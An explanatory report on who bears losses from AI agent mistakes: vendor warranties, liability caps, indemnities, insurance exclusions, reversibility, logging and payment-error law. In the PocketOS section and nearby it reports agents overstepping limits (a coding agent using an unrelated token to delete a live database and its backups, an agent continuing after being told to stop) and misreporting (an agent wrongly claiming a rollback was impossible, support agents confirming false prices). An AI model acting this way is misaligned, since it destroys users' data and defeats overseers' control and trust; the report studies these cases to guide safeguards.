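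## How vendor contracts and insurance divide the loss

Unlike outsiders, a deployer has a contract with the vendor. Suppose an online retailer rents a support agent for two years at $5,000 a month. After one of the vendor's updates, the agent starts giving late-delivery credits to customers whose parcels arrived on time. It gives 2,400 of these credits over three months, averaging $100 each, before an accountant notices. The retailer cannot recover the $240,000, and it spends another $60,000 on overtime and outside accountants to trace and correct the entries. Its total loss is $300,000, and no customer has any reason to sue.

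How much of this the vendor owes depends mostly on terms that the vendor wrote and that the retailer probably accepted with a click.

### What vendors promise about their agents

In its *Main Services Agreement* (2026), updated on 1 June, Salesforce gives a warranty, or contractual promise, that its services will "perform materially in accordance with the applicable Documentation", meaning mainly its published usage guides. If a guide describes a check of the delivery date and the agent skips it, Salesforce has probably broken this promise. If the agent makes the check but draws the wrong conclusion, the retailer would have to find a sentence in a guide that rules out this error to show a breach.

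Sierra, which sells customer service agents, makes a similar promise in its *Platform Services Agreement* (updated 20 August 2026). But it also has customers acknowledge that the agent's output may be "inaccurate, incomplete or otherwise inappropriate for a given use case", because large language models are non-deterministic. Model developers promise less. Anthropic, in its undated *Commercial Terms of Service*, expressly declines to warrant that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free".

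Sellers of AI salespeople make different promises about performance. In its *Terms of Use*, last updated on 29 April 2026, Artisan promises that its service will perform "in all material respects as described in the Documentation". Two clauses later, it provides the service "as is" and disclaims all warranties. In a dispute, a customer would rely on the first clause and Artisan on the second, and courts often let the more specific promise prevail. 11x's *Terms and Conditions*, dated 5 March 2025, contain only the "as is" clause and a promise to use reasonable efforts to minimize errors and interruptions.

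AI vendors don't usually promise even that their product will match its documentation. According to Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, 17% of the AI contracts in one study included this warranty, compared with 42% of contracts for ordinary subscription software.

A broken warranty may also bring the customer very little. If Salesforce does not fix the problem within 30 days of written notice, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract and get back the prepaid fees for the remaining months. If the retailer had paid six months ahead, it would receive $30,000. Artisan offers only "prompt correction". Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025), which govern Fin and still carry the company's old name, offer a correction or a refund of unused prepaid fees, but only to customers who complain within 30 days of first noticing the fault. Sierra's warranty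 clause does not limit remedies in this way, so its customers can claim damages up to the liability cap.

Some vendors promise a certain level of availability, which doesn't cover accuracy. Under Intercom's *Service Level Agreement* (2025), Fin counts as available when it "can generate text responses to customer inquiries", so an agent that answered every question wrongly would still meet the target. Intercom's separate terms for AI products exclude any service level agreement for them, so a customer may not be able to enforce this promise.

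### The customer's duty to check

The vendors make the deployer responsible for finding errors. Intercom's undated *Additional Product Terms* tell customers not to rely on any output without evaluating it independently, including "by using human review". In a guide for customers' lawyers, Intercom adds that the customer must test Fin's training before going live, even if the instructions came from Intercom's own templates. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make customers "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of outputs.

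Artisan sells its agent Ava as a teammate, but its contract makes customers responsible for approving agents' messages "where technically feasible". Customers are also responsible for every message sent after they "enable, or fail to disable, the autopilot feature", which lets Ava do a salesperson's job alone.

Sierra's terms are the hardest to reconcile with each other. In Sierra's *Horizon Service-Specific Terms* (2026), customers of Horizon, its outbound sales product, acknowledge that agents will act "without human review of each individual action". The general agreement still makes the customer responsible for evaluating output before relying on it, which the customer cannot do if the agent has already sent the message. In practice, this duty lets Sierra answer that the customer should have caught the mistake.

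Full review also cost more than it saved in the earlier refund example, so a sensible deployer would check only the riskiest cases, which is less than its vendor's terms require.

That choice could count against the deployer in a dispute with a third party. The vendor's terms do not bind a neighbour whose property was flooded, but the neighbour's lawyer can ask to see them. If the deployer signed an acknowledgement that the agent makes mistakes and needs human review, that is good evidence that the deployer could foresee the mistake and was careless to leave the agent unsupervised all night.

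Other clauses make it harder for customers to find out how often AI agents make mistakes. Salesforce forbids customers to access its services "for purposes of monitoring their availability, performance or functionality". The clause is presumably aimed at competitors, but its wording also covers a retailer that wants to count wrong credits. Intercom forbids customers to publish information about how well its services perform, so one shop cannot readily learn from another how often Intercom's agent, Fin, makes mistakes.

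### Caps and excluded losses

A liability cap is the most one party can recover from the other, whatever went wrong. Salesforce limits its liability to what the customer paid for the relevant service in the twelve months before the first incident, "whether an action is in contract or tort". Under a similar clause, the vendor would owe at most a fifth of the loss, because the retailer paid $60,000 in that period.

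The vendor owes that much only if it broke a promise that entitles the retailer to damages. If it never promised accuracy and the agent performed as documented, the retailer has no contract claim. A negligence claim would face the usual objection that the loss is purely economic, and the cap covers negligence too.

A second clause excludes whole categories of loss. Salesforce, Sierra, Intercom and Anthropic all exclude lost profits and "consequential" loss, and all but Intercom also list lost revenue. Courts call a loss consequential when it results from the customer's particular circumstances and not from the breach in the ordinary way. The retailer would argue that its $240,000 is a direct loss because the agent gave the money away. The vendor would call it lost revenue, because credits reduce what customers pay for goods. The $60,000 spent on accountants is more likely to be a direct loss,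 since anyone would expect wrong entries to need correcting, but vendors also exclude "incidental" costs and would argue that this is one.

The table applies each company's published terms to the retailer's loss. The last column assumes that the retailer had a valid claim and that the terms allow recovery for that kind of loss.

| Terms | Promise about performance | Most the retailer could recover |
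|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, June 2026 | Matches the documentation | A refund of unused prepaid fees for a broken warranty; $60,000 for other breaches |
| Sierra, August 2026 | Matches the documentation, but output may be inaccurate | $60,000 |
| Intercom, April 2025 | Matches the documentation, with no warranty for AI output | Correction or a refund of unused prepaid fees for a broken warranty; $60,000 for other breaches |
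| Artisan, April 2026 | Matches the documentation, but also "as is" | Correction for a faulty service; $10,000 for other breaches |
| 11x, March 2025 | "As is" | Nothing for errors; $60,000 for other breaches |
| Anthropic, undated | None on accuracy | $60,000, if the retailer paid Anthropic directly |

Artisan's liability limit is low because it is either twelve months' fees or $10,000, whichever is less. The $10,000 limit therefore applies to a customer who pays more than about $833 a month for a year.

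Small differences in wording can matter as much. Salesforce and Sierra base the cap on fees paid before the first incident, while Intercom bases it on fees paid or payable before the claim. If the retailer paid monthly and the faulty update came two months after it started, the cap under Salesforce's or Sierra's wording would be $10,000. A customer that pays monthly under such a cap therefore has the least protection in its first months, when it knows least about how the agent behaves. Paying a year in advance would raise the cap to $60,000, but the retailer would then have more prepaid money at risk.

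All six companies in the table cap their liability. A widely repeated but poorly sourced figure puts the share of AI vendors that do so at 88%. But published terms are only a vendor's opening offer. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) examined 880 vendors' forms and 289 negotiated agreements, and treated the negotiated ones as the test of what the market accepts. A large deployer can ask for a higher cap on particular risks. Sierra's form doubles the cap for breaches of its data protection terms that cause a security incident. A retailer could ask for a doubled cap on payments outside its written policy, though a shop that signs up online will not get it.

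Vendors have a fair argument for liability caps. Suppose a vendor earns $60,000 a year from each retailer, and each retailer has a 2% yearly chance of a $300,000 loss. Covering that loss in full would cost the vendor an average of $6,000 a year per customer, so it would have to raise its price by at least a tenth. The retailer can also reduce some risks more cheaply than the vendor can, for instance by setting a daily limit on credits. But only the vendor can test an update before releasing it, and if it skips the test, a $60,000 cap leaves it bearing at most 20% of a $300,000 loss. A warranty of disciplined testing, with a higher cap for breaches, would suit both sides better than one cap for every kind of mistake.

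The vendor has the same problem with its own supplier. Suppose it has 200 such customers and pays a model developer $200,000 a month. If a faulty model costs each customer $300,000, the total loss is $60 million. If the vendor is liable to all of them up to the cap, it owes $12 million. Under a clause like Anthropic's, it could recover at most $2.4 million from the developer. If the difference bankrupted the vendor, its customers would receive less than the cap.

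### Who defends whom

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from claims by outsiders. Salesforce, Sierra, Intercom and Anthropic all promise to defend the businesses that buy their services against claims that those services infringe intellectual property. Anthropic does not cap this indemnity and, unlike Sierra and Intercom, also covers the model's outputs. None of the four offers an indemnity for claims by a customer the agent misled or a neighbour whose stock the agent ruined.

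Artisan has the lowest cap of the six but the broadest indemnity. Artisan and its customers each promise to cover outsiders' claims arising from their own breach of warranty, breach of law, data breach, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Artisan's liability under this promise is limited to $2 million. The indemnity would not help the retailer, whose loss is its own rather than an outsider's claim, but it might help a deployer sued over something Artisan did. The customer's promise has no stated limit and expressly includes claims over the legality of the agent's messages.

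Contracts often require the deployer to indemnify the vendor. Customers using Sierra's Horizon must defend Sierra against claims over outbound calls and messages, including claims by regulators, unless Sierra broke the agreement or ignored an opt-out that the customer had properly recorded. If Sierra faced the $5 million in claims from the earlier example of illegal calls, the deployer might have to pay that sum and Sierra's legal fees.

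The same terms cover an agent that offers too large a discount. Actions that follow the customer's configuration are "deemed authorized by Customer", but the terms treat any commercial offer the agent communicates as made by the customer, without mentioning the configuration. If the wholesaler's sales agent in the earlier example had run on Horizon, its offer of chairs at 40% off would count as the wholesaler's own in any dispute with Sierra, even though the agent ignored a 10% limit. The wholesaler could still argue that Sierra's documentation promised agents would respect such limits, because the clause preserves that obligation.

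Intercom's terms may go further. Its AI product terms classify everything Fin writes as the deployer's "Customer Data". Under the main terms, the deployer is "solely responsible for the accuracy, content and legality" of that data and must indemnify Intercom, without a cap, against outsiders' claims relating to it. Read literally, these clauses would make a shop pay Intercom's damages and legal fees if the shop's customer sued Intercom over a false answer from Fin. A court might not accept that reading, because the classification also settles who owns the text, and judges tend to interpret unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. A careful deployer would still ask Intercom to change the clause.

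Frankfurt Kurnit notes that deployers can ask vendors to indemnify them for an agent's unauthorised conduct, and that vendors can make human oversight a condition of the contract. A deployer that accepts both clauses should check that it can provide the required oversight. If the indemnity lapses whenever nobody reviewed the action, it will be worth little for an agent that runs unsupervised.

### When courts refuse to enforce the terms

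English courts can refuse to enforce a cap on a vendor's liability under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. When a business customer buys on a vendor's written standard terms, the vendor must show that the cap was reasonable when the parties made the contract. In *St Albans City and District Council v ICL* (1996), faulty software overstated the number of people liable for a local tax, which led a council to set the rate too low. The supplier's standard terms limited its liability to £100,000, and the council claimed about £1.3 million. The courts refused to apply the limit, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance and the council had little power to negotiate.

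Five years later, in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson*, the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's cap at the contract price. Both companies were experienced and had negotiated the terms, and the judges thought them better placed than a court to decide what was fair. Under these two decisions, a small shop that clicked to accept has a better chance of defeating a cap than a large retailer that negotiated with the help of lawyers. But the shop may not be able to use the Act at all, because it does not usually apply to a contract under foreign law. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, Irish law governs contracts with British customers.

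German courts are stricter. They review standard terms even in contracts between businesses, and generally reject clauses that limit liability for gross negligence (an exceptionally serious lack of care). They strike out a clause that goes too far instead of narrowing it, so a vendor whose cap fails can face unlimited liability.

Courts in the United States normally hold a business to a liability cap it has accepted, with exceptions for serious misconduct. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court held that neither a complete exclusion of liability nor a cap would protect a fire alarm company if a jury found it grossly negligent. The company's dispatcher had misunderstood a call from a Manhattan skyscraper and then disregarded the building's fire signals. A vendor that saw hundreds of reports of wrong credits and kept the faulty update running might be in a similar position.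 Forgetting one test before an update would more likely be ordinary negligence, which the cap covers.

California law, which Salesforce applies to most customers in the Americas, bars a party from excusing itself from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a party also cannot cap the damages it owes for wilful injury. The ruling did not bar caps on damages for ordinary breaches of contract.

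The retailer's best chance of escaping the cap is to prove misrepresentation. Suppose a salesperson told it that the agent gets 99% of credits right, but the vendor's own tests showed 90%. Salesforce's agreement replaces all earlier "proposals or representations", so the figure would not become a term of the contract. But courts in England and California do not let a company use such wording to escape liability for its own fraud, and in England a clause that excludes liability for an innocent or careless misrepresentation must also be reasonable. A buyer that relies on an advertised accuracy rate should ask the vendor to write it into the contract, and treat a refusal as a reason to doubt the figure.

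### Why the terms stop at the deployer

A contract normally binds only the parties that agreed to it. Salesforce states that its agreement has no third-party beneficiaries, so the retailer's customers cannot use it to claim against Salesforce. Salesforce also cannot use the cap against those customers. Artisan's terms purport to limit its liability to "any third party", but a stranger who received a false email from Ava never accepted those terms. An outsider with a tort claim against the vendor can therefore recover the full amount, except in France, where the cap may apply.

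Astris Law's *When Your AI Agent Gets It Wrong, Who Carries the Can?* (2026) describes deployers as "squeezed from both sides", because they are fully liable to their customers but can recover little from their vendors. Vendor contracts do not bind regulators either. In 2022 an Australian court ordered the travel site Trivago to pay A$44.7 million for misleading consumers, partly through an algorithm that favoured hotel offers from the sites that paid it most. If Trivago had rented that algorithm for $5,000 a month under a contract that capped the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, it could have recovered at most $60,000 of the penalty.

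The deployer can try to limit its liability in its terms with customers, but consumer law prevents it from simply passing on the vendor's cap. A British shop cannot contract out of a consumer's right to a refund for faulty goods. The deployer has more freedom in contracts with other businesses, so a wholesaler might reasonably limit its liability for an agent's wrong quote to the value of the order.

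### Paying by result

Some vendors charge only when the agent succeeds, so they share some of the risk of failure. An Intercom executive told Stripe that the company now carries "a lot of the risk" because it charges per outcome for its agent, Fin. Intercom risks earning less if Fin resolves fewer cases than expected, but this risk does not include the deployer's cost when Fin resolves a case wrongly.

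A customer who receives an unexpected $100 seldom writes again, so each of the retailer's 2,400 wrong credits would probably count as a resolution. At $0.99 per outcome, the vendor would earn about $2,376 from them, and returning all of it would cover less than 1% of the $240,000 in credits. According to another Stripe article, Fin was handling more than a million resolutions a week. If 1% of a million were wrong answers that customers believed, its vendor would earn $9,900 a week from them at the list price.

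Intercom's guarantees have the same limit. Its *Fin Guarantee* (2025), effective from 23 June, lets a new customer that has used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations get its Fin fees back within 90 days, up to $1 million. *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* also offers $1 million to customers with more than 250,000 conversations a month if they join a special programme and Fin resolves fewer than 65% of their conversations.

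That second offer puts the vendor's money at stake. The company says Fin resolves 76% of conversations on average. At that rate, a customer with 250,000 conversations a month would pay about $188,000 at the list price, so the guarantee is worth a little over five months' fees. But the payment depends on how many conversations Fin closes, so a version that gave credits to everyone who asked might easily pass the 65% test.

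Fini (2024) lets large customers cancel after 90 days and owe nothing if its agent misses targets that include automatically resolving 90% of eligible queries. The customer still bears any other losses. Sierra charges more as more conversations reach the agreed outcomes, and its fees are non-refundable, according to its AWS Marketplace listing.

A contract could instead tie payment to correct results. The retailer and the vendor might have a person check 500 random credits a month and make the vendor pay half the value of errors above a 2% rate. In the example, the agent handled about 15,000 conversations in three months and gave a wrong credit in 16% of them. The vendor would owe half of the roughly $210,000 in errors above the 2% allowance, and would have seen the problem in the first monthly sample. Few vendors would accept this clause without charging more, but it would give them a reason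 to test updates, which a $0.99 refund does not.

### Which existing policies might pay

Most of the insurance policies that companies hold were written before AI agents did office work. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li's article for actuaries, sorts some hypothetical mistakes by the policy they would affect. An agent leaking its login details would fall under cyber insurance. An insurer's agent misreading a shared inbox and sending a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant would fall under errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers claims over mistakes in professional services and which British insurers call professional indemnity.

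The table extends this to mistakes from earlier sections.

| Mistake | Policy that might respond | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent floods the bookshop | General liability, which covers injury and damage to others' property | An exclusion for generative AI |
| The agent gives a client wrong advice, and the client sues | E&O | The policy may list only certain services, and many shops have none |
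| The agent shows a customer somebody else's records | Cyber | The policy may require an intrusion or a breach of security |
| A stranger tricks the agent into a refund | Crime | The policy may not cover a payment the agent had permission to make |
| The agent gives away $240,000 in credits | Usually none | Nobody attacked the retailer, stole from it or sued it |

The retailer bears the loss in the last row. Liability insurance pays when somebody claims against the policyholder, and the customers who received free credits have nothing to claim. Insurers have generally treated honest mistakes in a company's own accounts as a cost of doing business. When a human clerk gives away money by mistake, the employer usually has no cover either, but a clerk would take far longer to give 2,400 wrong credits and would probably talk to a colleague before the end.

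Even when a policy could apply, its coverage is open to dispute if it doesn't mention AI. Insurers had the same problem with computer attacks, which older property policies neither expressly covered nor expressly excluded. They called it "silent cyber" and eventually added clear wording. Until a policy mentions AI, a deployer can argue that it covers a flood even if an AI agent opened the valve, and the deployer will often be right. Insurers have begun writing AI exclusions because of that argument.

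### The exclusions of 2026

Many American insurers base their policies on standard wording published by the data company Verisk. In January 2026 Verisk introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning software that learns to produce text, images or other content. One version removes general liability cover for injury, property damage, defamation and similar harms arising from generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for defamation and similar harms, which insurers call personal and advertising injury. Each insurer decides whether to use the exclusions, so two shops with the same agent may have different cover.

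W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for E&O and directors' policies. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI, which could include claims over an agent's actions and claims against directors for failing to supervise it.

If the careless property manager had the broader Verisk exclusion, its insurer would probably refuse to pay the bookshop's $40,000. The bookshop would still have a valid claim but would have to collect from the manager's own money. An exclusion therefore hurts outsiders too, particularly when the deployer is a one-person business.

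The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and courts interpret unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. The outcome will depend largely on which part of the system failed. In the shop where somebody typed fourteen days instead of thirty, ordinary code refused the refunds, and the language model only passed on the result. The shop could argue that the loss arose from a typing error and not from generative AI. But American courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly, and the insurer would answer that the model was part of the chain of events. Without a log that separates the two steps, neither side could prove much.

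A deployer should ask about these exclusions when it first connects an agent to money or machinery, because an insurer can add one at the next yearly renewal.

### Cover for the agent's own mistakes

A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. A vendor promises its customers a certain accuracy, and Munich Re covers the vendor's cost if the system falls short, so a young vendor can offer a warranty it could not afford alone. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling insurance against AI mistakes, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, audits agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that pass.

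These policies do not pay for every mistake. The Armilla cover starts with a test of the model and insures against a fall below the expected performance. If an agent is right 95% of the time when the policy starts and later drops to 85%, the insurer may pay. If the agent is still right 95% of the time, the policy may not cover a mistake that misleads a customer.

This kind of cover would suit the retailer's loss if the policy included the retailer's own losses as well as claims by others. The agent rarely gave a wrong credit before the update, but did so in 16% of conversations afterwards. If it had been wrong 4% of the time from the first day, the retailer might have lost the same $240,000 in a year, but the insurer would have treated that as a known cost of using the agent, leaving the retailer to recover it through a better contract or a better agent.

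According to Li, agents are hard to insure because they leave a thin record of what they did and behave differently from one run to the next. He gives the example of an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, after which it was not easy to reconstruct what had happened and why. Insurers may therefore require the deployer to keep logs, limit the agent's permissions and report incidents quickly, and may refuse a claim if the deployer has not done so.

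The lack of claims data affects the price of insurance. Suppose a policy would pay $250,000 for a loss like the retailer's. If the yearly chance of such a loss is 1%, the insurer needs $2,500 a year to cover it, before costs and profit. At 5%, it needs $12,500. Nobody yet has enough years of claims to know which estimate is closer to the truth, so a cautious insurer will base its price on the higher one or set a low limit on what the policy pays.

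One faulty update could cause losses on the same night at 2,000 shops that use the same agent, whereas fires at different shops are mostly unrelated. If each shop claimed $250,000, insurers would owe $500 million at once. Insurers can limit the total they pay for one model or one event, so a deployer should check its policy for such a limit as well as for the amount it pays per claim.

### Who pays the $300,000

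Suppose the retailer has a policy that covers its own losses from an agent's errors, with a deductible of $50,000, which is the part of a loss the policyholder pays itself. The vendor has broken a promise and pays the full $60,000 allowed by the cap, which leaves $240,000. The retailer pays the first $50,000 of that, and the insurer pays the other $190,000.

| Vendor's promise | Insurance | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Retailer pays |
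|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | Covers agent errors, with sufficient limits | $60,000 | $190,000 | $50,000 |
| Broken | Covers agent errors up to $100,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 |
| Broken | Excludes AI | $60,000 | $0 | $240,000 |
| Never made | Covers agent errors, with sufficient limits | $0 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Never made | Excludes AI | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |

With adequate insurance, the retailer pays $50,000 whether or not the vendor made a promise, and the vendor's cap matters mainly to the insurer. An insurer that pays a claim takes over the policyholder's rights against whoever caused the loss, which lawyers call subrogation. The retailer's insurer could pay it $250,000 at once and then collect the $60,000 from the vendor. In England the result would match the first row, because the courts repay the insurer from such recoveries before the policyholder gets back its deductible.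 Some American states may let the policyholder recover first.

The insurer has no better claim against the vendor than the retailer had, so the cap also limits what the insurer can recover. Many policies therefore allow a customer to accept a vendor's cap before a loss but not to give up claims afterwards. If the retailer agreed to drop its claim in exchange for three free months from the vendor, it would save $15,000 but might lose $190,000 of insurance.

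## Stopping, reversing and repairing a mistake

Contracts and insurance determine who pays for a loss, but the size of the loss depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake and how much of it the company can undo.

Suppose that in the shop where somebody typed a return window of fourteen days instead of thirty, the agent wrongly refuses 200 refunds a month, at $100 each, and nobody notices for three months. The shop then owes $60,000 to 600 customers, most of whom don't know they are owed money. It has to stop the refusals, keep the records that explain them, find the 600 customers, refund them, compensate them for any further loss and change whatever allowed the error.

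### Which acts a company can undo

| What the agent did | Can the company undo it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a draft that waits for approval | Yes, by deleting it | Nothing |
| Changed a customer's record | Yes, if a copy of the old record exists where the agent can't reach it | Anything people did because of the wrong record |
| Charged a customer's card | Usually, with a refund | Some days without the money, perhaps an overdraft fee |
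| Sent an instant bank transfer | Only if the recipient gives the money back | A claim against the recipient |
| Emailed one customer's details to another | No | The recipient may have read and copied them |
| Told a customer that no refund was due | It can correct the answer | Whatever the customer did in the meantime, such as throwing the lamp away |

Payouts tells buyers that every action its finance agents take is reversible. That can be true of entries in the accounts, but it is only partly true of a bank transfer and can't be true of a reminder that wrongly accuses a good client of not paying.

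A company can often make an agent's action reversible by delaying it. If the company holds the agent's supplier payments until the next morning, someone can cancel any of them before they go out.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, written about thirty hours later.

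The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment. When its login details didn't match, it looked for others. In an unrelated file it found an API token, a kind of password that one program uses to access another, which Crane had created for managing web addresses. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that stored PocketOS's data. The volume held both the live database and Railway's backups of it. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation.

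Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the newest backup he could restore himself was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails. Some newer clients were still paying PocketOS through Stripe but were no longer in the PocketOS database.

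Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the customer has all its data back and that the company keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. The damage was therefore limited to a weekend of disruption and manual work at PocketOS and its clients.

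Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that did not work, and Railway for accepting such a destructive command without a second step. He put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the route the agent took gave them none. He disputed Crane's claim that every token had full powers, writing that narrower ones existed but that Railway's process for creating tokens hadn't made it obvious which to pick. The Daily WTF, a site about bad software, asked why PocketOS had stored the token in its code at all.

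Finance and support agents sold as digital employees depend on the same arrangement as coding agents. They hold tokens for Stripe, Shopify or a bank, and the system at the other end carries out any command that comes with a valid token. PocketOS had written safety rules for its coding agent, but the token still allowed the deletion. If a shop writes "never refund more than $100" in its agent's instructions but connects it with a token that can refund any amount, the model may exceed the limit. A limit set in the payment system would apply whatever the model did.

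Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including deletions of backups. Crane argues that destructive commands should also need a confirmation the agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent to a person's phone, and that backups should never share a volume with the original. Both ideas apply easily to an accounts agent that can change a supplier's bank details.

### Noticing the mistake and stopping it

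Customers are often the first to notice a mistake. In 2026 Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, emailed a customer that the price would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The email should have said $69.50 for 48 rolls, a rise of about 5%, but as written it more than doubled the price per roll. The customer asked the company's AI agent, which confirmed the false price instead of correcting it or passing the question to a person. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that the company then suspended the agent.

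Suspending the agent stopped new false answers but could not withdraw the earlier ones. If other subscribers received the same email, the company would have had to write to each of them and search the agent's conversations for other confirmations. Cursor's support agent "Sam" emailed an invented rule about devices, which stood for about three hours before the company corrected it on Reddit, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. Users were already cancelling by then.

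A company that relies on complaints will hear about overcharges quickly, but it may learn of windfalls late or not at all. Nobody complained about the retailer's 2,400 wrong credits, which came to roughly $2,700 a day. Suppose its genuine credits normally cost $400 a day. A daily limit of $1,000 would have stopped the agent on the first day of the faulty update and alerted someone to the problem. Random checks of the agent's decisions also help, though reviewers miss some errors.

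The off switch has to work from outside the model. Crane recounts that in December 2025 a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. Cancelling the agent's access tokens is more reliable than telling it to stop. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes how Robinhood, an American broker, lets customers run trading agents from a separate account with hard spending limits and a one-tap off button. Robinhood's terms still make the customer assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent".

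Stopping an agent halfway through a task can create a new error. If it has paid a refund but hasn't yet marked the order as refunded, the next person or agent to open the case may pay again. Whoever stops the agent therefore needs a list of its unfinished cases.

The deployer can usually stop, reverse and repair a mistake itself. If an update caused the error, only the vendor can withdraw the update and identify the other deployers that received it. The customer can do little more than complain or ask a bank to intervene.

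### Logs as evidence

After a mistake, a deployer may first ask the agent what happened. Crane did, and the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. He treats that list as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, because a language model will write a plausible explanation for almost anything, and the explanation need not match the process that led to the act. An agent can also be wrong about whether the damage can be undone. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a user's database and told the user a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered the data.

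Running the same question through the agent again proves little about what happened the first time. A&O Shearman, summarising the Mills Review of AI in retail finance for the FCA, reports that models may answer similar questions differently, which makes events difficult to reconstruct. A useful log therefore has to record the case as it happened: the customer's message, the model's version, the instructions in force, the data the agent fetched, the command it sent, the other system's reply and the name of anyone who approved the action. The vendor holds some of these records, so a deployer should request them in writing within days, before the vendor routinely deletes them.

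American federal courts can penalise a company that carelessly loses electronic records it should have kept for a foreseeable lawsuit. If the company destroyed them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to it. Good logs can also count against the company that kept them. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that when AI companies claimed a system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it had been following instructions.

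Even a complete log can be wrong, because it shows only what the system recorded. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, largely on records from Horizon, accounting software that turned out to have faults. A customer who disputes an agent's log should be able to check it against an independent record, such as a bank statement.

### Finding everyone affected

To find the customers affected by the mistyped return window, the shop can list every refund request the agent refused between the fifteenth and thirtieth day after delivery. If the shop didn't save the order data behind each refusal, it has to match conversations with orders by name and date. Where a match is doubtful, paying a $100 refund is likely to cost less than investigating.

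The shop may be tempted to repay only the customers who complain. If one in ten does, it repays $6,000 and keeps $54,000 that it owes to the others. The FCA's complaint rules make this harder for British financial firms, which must look for the root causes of complaints and consider contacting customers who may have suffered the same harm without complaining. Under data protection law, if an agent has emailed one customer's records to another, a company in the EU or Britain generally has 72 hours after learning of it to tell the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high.

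### Getting money back

If a shop's agent charges a customer's debit card twice, the customer can ask the shop for a refund or go to the bank. In the United States, the bank's duties come from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E, which Benton (2025) explains for the Federal Reserve in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*.

The customer can report an error by phone, but must do so within 60 days of the bank's sending the statement that shows it. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it puts the money back in the account in the meantime (90 for a debit card purchase in a shop). When the customer says a payment was unauthorised, the bank must prove otherwise or refund the payment, less the customer's own small share of the loss. Once it finds an error, it has one business day to correct it. These duties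 start only when the customer reports the error, so they don't help a customer who never reads the statement.

The customer's share of an unauthorised payment depends mainly on how quickly they report it. If a card is stolen, the customer is liable for at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days of learning of it, and at most $500 after that. A customer who doesn't report within 60 days of the statement can lose everything taken from then on, if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented the loss. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, according to *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025).

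Payments by a consumer's own AI agent fit these rules badly. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm, asks whether the consumer has authorised such a payment. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that someone who gives another person their payment credentials may be liable for transactions they never meant that person to make, and it expects this exception could also cover agents. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank can see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper allowed, so it may not be able to tell whether the agent exceeded its instructions. If a customer's agent orders twelve lamps instead of two, the shop may therefore end up arguing with the customer rather than the bank.

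Transfers through the two American instant payment services, FedNow and RTP, are irrevocable and can be as large as $10 million. The bank must still refund a consumer with a valid claim, even if it can't reverse the transfer, according to Benton (2025), in *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services*.

Regulation E doesn't protect deployers, because it covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If an accounts agent sends $9,000 to the wrong supplier by instant transfer, the bank has carried out an order with valid credentials, and the deployer normally has to try to recover the money from the recipient. The law usually requires recipients to return money paid by mistake, but there are exceptions, such as when they have already spent it in good faith.

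That claim can be slow. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon about $7.8 million in interest but sent them almost $900 million of its own money, even though three people had approved the payment. Some lenders kept about $500 million, and a trial judge let them. Citibank didn't win on appeal until September 2022. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before sending a transfer, and warn the payer if it doesn't. The check doesn't help if an accounts agent overrides the warning.

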